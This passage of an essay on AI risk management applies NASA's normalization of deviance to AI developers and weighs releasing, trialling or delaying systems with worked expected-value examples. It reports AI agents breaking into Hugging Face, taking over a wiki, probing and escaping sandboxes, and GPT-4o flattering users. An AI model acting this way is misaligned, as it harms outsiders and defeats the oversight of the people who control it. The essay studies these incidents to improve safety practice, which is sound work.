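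In further experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a dust storm might damage it. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data about failures, but also told one group about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt that the risk was lower.

A few lucky escapes should not change anyone's estimate of a risk very much. If each storm has a 40 per cent chance of disabling a rover, the rover will still survive three storms in a row about 22 per cent of the time.

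These experiments are limited because the participants made imaginary decisions, with no real spacecraft or career at stake. Organisations also have reviews that individuals lack, although NASA's did not help much. Becoming bolder after surviving a hazard can also be reasonable, because survival is some evidence of safety when nobody knows the true failure rate. Giving all participants the same data reduces this concern, but they may have doubted the data.

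A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people about hazards such as a hurricane approaching their home or a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. How an organisation describes a near miss may therefore affect what it does next.

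### Trusting agents because nothing has gone wrong

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Companies let language models take actions with serious consequences, even though the models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker uses prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually reduce human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time." Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

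The programmer Simon Willison (2025) worried about whether anybody would care about such attacks before they had caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

The shuttle calculation understates this problem. If an agent has read 10,000 web pages and none contained a malicious instruction, we can't infer from its record whether it would obey one. Attackers can also wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, so the risk can jump when a company trusts its agent with more access because of its good record.

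Rehberger describes a tendency but does not measure it. The argument would be much stronger with figures on how often companies stop requiring human approval for their agents' actions, and on what they base that decision. Some of these decisions may be sensible, such as relaxing a restriction based on evidence from testing the agent against thousands of planted attacks.

The same distinction applies to iterative deployment, which depends on developers changing their practices as they learn. Altman's promise to relax constraints as evidence comes in is reasonable if the evidence is good, but NASA's managers also believed they were learning from each flight. One way to tell learning from drift is to ask how likely the same uneventful record would be if the system were dangerous. The shuttle's record was 79 per cent likely on the engineers' estimate of the risk. A developer should also be able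 to explain what it understands now that it did not before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's engineers knew what was happening to the foam and the O-rings but never understood why it was happening.

### Money and competitors

Vaughan attributes much of the pressure at NASA to a *culture of production*, in which meeting the schedule mattered for the agency's annual funding from Congress as well as for its scientific aims. NASA halted flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay launches to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

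AI developers face similar pressure from customers who rely on a model and from their own staff. When OpenAI suspended its long-running model in 2026, an employee who writes as roon posted that it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress (quoted by Mowshowitz). That is a fair point in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows that a pause already slowed the company's research, and pauses will slow it more as staff hand more of their work to models. The disruption from a pause is certain and immediate, while the accident it might prevent may never happen.

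Competition can also raise the level of risk that seems normal. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because others have released similar ones. This is sometimes true, as it was when other groups had already replicated GPT-2. But the argument does not establish whether the total risk is acceptable, and it allows the total to rise gradually. Suppose ten companies take turns, and each allows itself 1 per cent more risk than the last one took. If each company does this once a month, the accepted risk will be 2.7 times as high after ten months.

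### Have developers loosened their commitments?

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework.

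Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its models' abilities outstripped its safety measures, and it gave up that unilateral commitment. Under the new policy, the company promised to report more publicly on risk and to delay only in narrower circumstances. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

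An earlier change at Anthropic looks more like NASA's treatment of the turbine blades. In May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard for the next level of risk so that it no longer required protection against some employees who might steal a model's weights. Shortly afterward, it released Claude Opus 4 under that level's safeguards. A developer may have good reasons to correct a flawed standard, but a correction made just before the standard takes effect deserves extra suspicion.

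These cases show that developers loosen commitments, but they don't show that uneventful releases were the reason. Kaplan pointed to competition, though a company is unlikely to announce that it has become complacent, and years without a catastrophe probably made such changes easier to defend. Developers have also acted cautiously at times, as when Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them.

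### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against a steady drift is that developers halted some of their work after things went wrong in 2026. OpenAI suspended its long-running model, then paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in and again after a later escape. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new rules. By contrast, managers at NASA and Thiokol never recommended before Challenger keeping the shuttle grounded until they had solved the O-ring problem.

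In Vaughan's account, however, NASA stopped for clear threats, sometimes for months, and gradually came to accept ambiguous ones. A break-in at another company is a clear threat, so stopping after one does not show how a developer will treat a less clear warning.

OpenAI remarked that earlier models had been less persistent and had given up without finding a way past the barrier that its long-running model overcame. Mowshowitz objected that looking for a vulnerability is not acceptable just because the model fails to find one. He also wrote that people had "become numb to all this", since they now expect misbehavior from models and respond only when it causes a practical problem.

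OpenAI did not announce that its agents had taken over a programming wiki, on the grounds that the episode resembled ones it had already disclosed. That reasoning is close to NASA's "in-family". Comparing each model only with the one before carries a similar danger. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. This was a real improvement, whereas the damage to NASA's O-rings was getting worse. But a large fall does not make the remaining rate acceptable, which has to be judged against a standard that does not change with each release.

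OpenAI's new monitoring rules are better evidence of a change in attitude, because they require staff to stop work when they cannot quickly explain a very serious alert. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, NASA's managers decided to go ahead because the engineers could not prove that the cold was dangerous.

It is too early to know whether these rules will last. NASA also made serious reforms after Challenger, but Vaughan reports that the agency never gave its new safety office the direct authority the commission had asked for, and that later management decisions and budget cuts undid some of the changes it made. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their new rules for only a few months, while the incidents were still recent and the public was watching. Keeping them will be harder after a year or two without a serious incident, when the rules still cost money and don't seem to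 be preventing anything.

### Practices that resist the drift

A developer can make its baseline harder to shift by writing down its limits before it sees the results, and by comparing every new system with the original limit as well as with its predecessor. It should still be able to correct a bad limit, but it can make that decision separately from any particular release, publish its reasons, and apply the new limit only to later systems. Exceptions need similar safeguards. Mulloy was responsible for the boosters' readiness to fly, and he also waived the constraint, flight after flight. A better rule would make each waiver expire and require someone outside the project to approve the next one.

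Outside reviewers need their own access to the evidence. NASA had an external safety panel, but it inspected infrequently and did not hear about problems that engineers had not classified as serious. Reviewers of an AI system should be able to choose which records to read and run their own tests, and should not need the developer's approval to keep their jobs. They should also see the uneventful cases, because the shuttle flights without O-ring damage revealed the effect of cold.

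Developers also have to decide in advance how strong a warning must be before somebody acts on it. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper from a National Academy of Engineering volume on accident precursors, proposes choosing such thresholds by analysis. But staff can come to treat a sensitive alarm as routine. Suppose one agent job in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous job but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff will see about 100 false alarms for each real one, and may start to dismiss every alarm. The developer can check for this by secretly planting dangerous-looking cases and counting how many the staff investigate.

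Finally, a developer can record near misses as failures and write down what would have happened in worse conditions. NASA counted no failures of the joints between booster segments in 24 flights. If it had counted every flight on which hot gas or heat reached the seals in those joints, it would have counted seven failures in 23 flights. Similarly, when an agent searches for a way out of its sandbox and gives up, the developer should record the search as a failure of the model, as well as recording that the sandbox held.

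## Deciding whether to release, run a trial or wait

Firm limits and outside reviewers can help a developer read its evidence honestly, but the developer still has to decide what to do with a system that may be unsafe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and preventing it, as a regulator does when it keeps a drug off the market. *Resilience* means being able to cope with a danger once it appears, and learning from it. His example of resilience was a drug industry that can develop new treatments for new diseases.

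Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy because nobody can tell in advance which of many imagined dangers will prove real, and a society that spends its money on the wrong ones has less left for the danger that arrives. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. But in the chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation is preferable only if people know what will go wrong, when it will happen, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then act on that knowledge.

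These conditions seem too strict when the harm is very large. Nobody knew when a great tsunami would next hit Fukushima, but a higher sea wall would still have been worth building. Anticipation also explains part of Wildavsky's own evidence. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, quotes his comparison of the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed thousands. He attributed the difference to wealth, which gives a society spare resources for coping with shocks. But California also had building codes meant to prevent deaths in future earthquakes. Seth Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found conventional risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable for such threats.

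The timing of a decision is also difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time its harms are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol followed this course. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct cheaply, so that discovering a harm late does less damage.

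### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system will bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is unsafe, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe. The units don't matter. Never releasing it is worth 0. Releasing it to everybody at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

The system is probably safe, but release is still a bad bet because the possible loss is so much larger than the benefit.

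Now suppose the developer first runs a trial at 1 per cent of full scale. If the system is safe, the trial brings a benefit of 0.1 and the full release brings another 10. If it is unsafe, the trial does 2 units of damage and has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the fault, in which case the developer cancels the release. If the trial misses the fault, the developer goes ahead and loses 200. The whole plan is worth

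0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.2 × 200) ≈ 4.9

The trial makes the plan worthwhile only because it is likely to find the fault. The plan breaks even when the chance of detection is about 56 per cent. Below that, a clean result is too weak as evidence to justify a full release. With these stakes, a full release is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. A clean result from a trial with 80 per cent detection lowers that chance from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. With 50 per cent detection, a clean result lowers it only to 5.3 per cent, so the developer still shouldn't release.

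| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Release at once | −11 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Trial with 80% detection, then release if clean | 4.9 |
| Trial with 63% detection, then release if clean | 1.5 |
| Trial with 50% detection, then release if clean | −1.1 |
| Trial in which an unsafe system causes the whole loss | −10.9 |

The fourth row uses the detection rate from the closely watched chatbot trial described earlier. Without close review, that trial would have only a 2 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and this plan would be almost as bad as releasing at once.

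In the bottom row, limiting the scale of a trial does not limit the damage, perhaps because the system can escape or copy itself, so the developer does better to wait. Many cases will lie somewhere in between. With 80 per cent detection, the trial stops being worthwhile when an unsafe system has about a 31 per cent chance of causing the whole loss during it. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect argue that this chance is close to 100 per cent for the first system that can escape correction.

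If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, the trial has to catch about 96 per cent of faults to break even. Above about 9,000, even a trial that always finds the fault is not worth running, because 1 per cent of the damage is already too much.

People disagree most about the 10 per cent risk, which nobody can measure for a new kind of system. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't change the decision. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent would value immediate release at 3.7 and the trial with 80 per cent detection at 8.5, so they should still want the trial unless the delay would do a lot of harm. But someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent would value the trial at −5.5 and should want to wait. These two people would do better to look for research that could settle their disagreement about the risk than to argue about the trial's design.

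### What people can learn by waiting

Waiting has no value in the example only because nobody learns anything in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of learning before an irreversible choice in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. A landowner can put off clearing a forest until next year but can't undo the clearing once it's done. Arrow and Fisher showed that the landowner should reduce the expected benefit of clearing now to account for losing the chance to decide later, even if they aren't averse to risk.

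Suppose the loss from an unsafe AI system is 60 rather than 200. Immediate release then has a positive value, 9 − 6 = 3. But if a year of research could show for certain whether the system is safe, waiting and releasing it only if it is would be worth 9, before subtracting the loss from delay. The developer should wait unless that loss is more than 6. Economists call this extra value of keeping a choice open *quasi-option value*.

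#### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, a new technology makes every sector of the economy grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to stop using it. A sector should adopt it once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so adoption should spread from the least dangerous sectors to the most dangerous.

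Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, causes damage worth one to five times each affected sector's output, and leaves half the sectors that adopted the technology unable to switch back. On these assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

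In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

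Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because they count only the damage that falls on them. Governments could correct this with a tax in each sector that reflects the damage to others. If that is impractical, they could let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until the danger looks small enough.

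#### Gans's reply

The length of those delays depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however much they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses the term "lab learning" for this kind of learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, where only real use reveals the harm.

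In Gans's model there are two periods. Suppose that full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 10 per period, and does 50 of damage per period if it is harmful. Let *µ* be the chance that it is harmful. If nobody can learn anything, using it pays only when *µ* is below 1 in 5. But suppose that full use in the first period always reveals the harm, and that people can then stop. Ignoring the small discount that Gans applies to the future, the plan is worth

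10 − 50*µ* + 10(1 − *µ*)

The total expected gain over the two periods is positive whenever *µ*, the chance of harm, is below 1 in 3. A cautious planner who puts that chance at 25 per cent should therefore adopt the system. The expected loss in the first period is 2.5, but the expected gain in the second is 7.5 because of what people learn in the first.

Gans's results for the first period depend on whether people can reverse their adoption of AI. Here an optimist is someone who thinks adoption is worthwhile on current evidence, and a pessimist is someone who doesn't.

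| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and some pessimists adopt a little to learn |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

The case for fast adoption depends on heavy use exposing the harm within one period. Vioxx shows the risk of relying on this, since tens of millions of people took the drug while its makers and regulators argued about the evidence. Gans's argument is also mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not human extinction.

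Both papers use schools as an example but draw opposite lessons from it. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans replies that laboratory tests can't show how students and teachers will adapt over several years. Both points are plausible, and together they illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, since educators may have to use the technology to learn its effects, but using it may make it hard to remove. One way to address this is to introduce the technology in a limited number of randomly chosen schools and compare those schools with the rest.

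In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from his model when adoption is reversible, because the model then favours adopting fully or not at all. Small trials make sense if adoption is hard to undo, or if careful observation lets a small trial reveal as much as a large one.

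Regulators often won't know which kind of learning applies. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the rule that gives a regulator the best worst-case guarantee, however the developer learns. Their rule combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. If bad news leads a developer to stop, stopping is right for the public too, because the developer has more to gain from continuing. The limit is for developers that continue when they should have stopped.

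### The lives lost by waiting for better cars

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate this harm for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on American roads when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. In some scenarios, the difference was more than half a million lives.

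Most of the benefit of releasing self-driving cars early has to come from later years. About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. If cars that were 10 per cent safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 370 of those deaths a year. Cars that were 75 per cent safer would prevent nearly 2,800 with the same share of the driving. The case for early release therefore depends on how quickly people adopt the cars and how much the cars improve through use. If a fatal crash turned the public against the technology, early release could save fewer lives than waiting.

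A regulator would also have trouble telling when cars had become 10 per cent safer. The statistics Kalra and Paddock used a year earlier imply that confirming a 10 per cent lower death rate would take more than 20 billion miles of driving. A change in the injury rate can be confirmed sooner because injuries are more common. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers while the service was still small, which suggests that the choice may be less stark than the study implied.

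The study gives good reason to count the harm that continues during a delay, but its conclusion does not transfer directly to advanced AI. Each crash kills at most a few people, so a city can discover that a car is dangerous and take it off the road before the losses become enormous. Kalra and Groves could also compare deaths caused by self-driving cars with deaths caused by human drivers. An AI developer has to weigh possible medical advances against harms of a different kind, and most of those harms have no baseline comparable to the death rate from human driving.

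### Resilience, early rules and pacing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Organisations need time to change how they work, and safety concerns slow them further. Developers of driverless cars, for example, used each round of driving to improve the next but could expand only a little each time, so the process took more than 20 years.

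Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience to its catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But they praise the regulations that curbed automated trading after the 2010 Flash Crash, when share prices briefly collapsed, and they want similar action as people begin to use AI for other high-stakes work.

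"AI as Normal Technology" is persuasive about work where somebody has to approve each expansion of an AI system's use. It describes a program from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. A hospital that tried it on one ward could have discovered the failure before relying on it everywhere.

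They see the risks of AI as coming mainly from its deployment rather than its development, so their view explains less about harm that doesn't need widespread adoption. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had adopted the models involved. Slow adoption across the economy gives people time to learn from ordinary users' problems, but little protection against a system that escapes from its developer.

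#### Karnofsky on releasing rules early

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks companies should iterate on safety rules as well as products. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues that they should adopt rough safety policies early, notice what goes wrong and revise them. His main example is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to introduce particular safeguards if a model acquires a particular dangerous ability. He compares these commitments to a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can put to use.

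Karnofsky argues for adopting rules early and revising them, because mature risk management could take decades. Nobody can study how much a future model would help someone make a biological weapon until that model exists, and by then the danger may be serious. Waiting for proper evidence before adopting any rules would leave people unprotected. The argument for iterating on rules is stronger than the one for releasing AI systems early, because a company can usually withdraw a clumsy rule without having endangered anybody.

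But revision can also weaken a rule. Karnofsky suggests that critics watch how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they listed as open. The number of revisions alone is a poor measure of learning, because it would include the one in which Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. A more useful record would show what evidence prompted each revision and whether the new rule would have caught past failures.

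Governments find such revision harder because each change to a law can mean another political fight. Karnofsky suggests they start by requiring outside audits while leaving the details to companies, or set up expert institutes with limited powers. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

#### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the whole industry down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have done much with the extra time. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly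 reduce the risk.

In the worked example's terms, Amodei thinks waiting has become more valuable because researchers would now learn more while they waited. This is also an argument for having built today's models, since researchers need models to study. But it doesn't require releasing each new model to the public. The work on hidden reasoning at OpenAI and Google shows that researchers can learn a great deal from experiments inside a company.

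*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
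3. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
4. After building a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

Checking a model before training and internal use addresses the bottom row of the worked example, because some systems could do serious damage before anybody outside the company uses them. The waiting period is meant to keep people involved as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

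Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on the fault. People noticed the updated GPT-4o's flattery within days, so similar faults could show up during the wait if enough people were using the model. The wait would not reveal harm that takes a year to appear. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which its staff can still use a new model for safety and security research if they judge it safe for internal use.

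In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports requiring risk assessments and testing but doubts that the requirements will have "teeth". A company could satisfy a weak legal standard with a report that reveals little. He also writes that AI companies have not given the evaluators they already host full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. In the worked example, the power to block unsafe models helps little unless the assessment is likely to find the fault, so evaluators' access to evidence may matter more than how long the company waits.

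Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In the worked example, a ban is the right choice if even a trial could cause the whole loss and research can't yet rule that out. Making the ban permanent would also require assuming that research will never be able to rule it out.

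Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A rival reduces the value of waiting. If there is an even chance that somebody else will release the same system at once when the developer waits, waiting is worth −5.5 instead of 0, which is still better than the trial's −10.9. The dangerous trial becomes as good a choice as waiting only when the rival's release is almost certain. If all companies assume that their rivals will release, they can make this true by releasing their own systems, which is a reason to prefer rules that bind the whole industry.

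### Who bears the risk

The worked example adds up gains and losses without asking who receives them. Suppose the developer gets all the benefit but owns assets worth only 20, so it can never pay more than that in compensation. For the company, releasing at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

even though it is worth −11 to society as a whole. The company would still slightly prefer the trial with 80 per cent detection, which is worth about 8.5 to it. But if the delay let a competitor take a fifth of the benefit, the company would do better to skip the trial.

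Legal liability narrows this gap by making a company pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules alongside new regulation, so that a company that failed to take reasonable care could still be liable even if it had obeyed the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees, and both say that liability is not enough by itself. A company cannot pay more than it has, and compensation cannot help people who have died.

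Even a trial with a good expected value can be unfair to the people exposed to it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as a *social experiment*, because people can discover some of its effects only once it is in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts principles from medical research to decide when such an experiment is acceptable.

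Medical researchers normally need the consent of each participant. That rule doesn't work well for a technology that affects whole populations, because one person's refusal could stop everybody else from using it. Van de Poel instead asks for several protections that together respect people's right to decide. Those affected should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should have extra protection or be left out, and hazards and benefits should be shared fairly. Any harm should be reversible, or the victims should receive compensation.

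He also asks whether there is any other reasonable way to gain the same knowledge. This condition limits the case for learning from deployment, because a developer can't justify exposing the public to a fault that it could have found in a laboratory. If the developer can learn only from use, it should contain the risks, expand gradually and be willing to stop.

Driverless taxis meet many of these conditions. Passengers choose to ride. Although pedestrians don't choose to share the street with the cars, their state government represents them and can withdraw a company's permits, as California did with Cruise. Pedestrians also benefit if the cars hit fewer of them than human drivers do.

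OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so people who turned to ChatGPT during a mental-health crisis had no chance to decline the new version. They were also among the people most likely to be harmed by the new version's flattery, while OpenAI gained from a model that users rated highly.

Hugging Face was in an even worse position because it had not agreed to OpenAI's cybersecurity test, could not withdraw, and learned only after the break-in that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Asking every organisation on the internet for consent would be impossible, so a test that could reach outsiders needs approval from a body that represents them. Amodei's proposed authority could be that body if it had the power to refuse a test before it began and answered to the public instead of to the companies.
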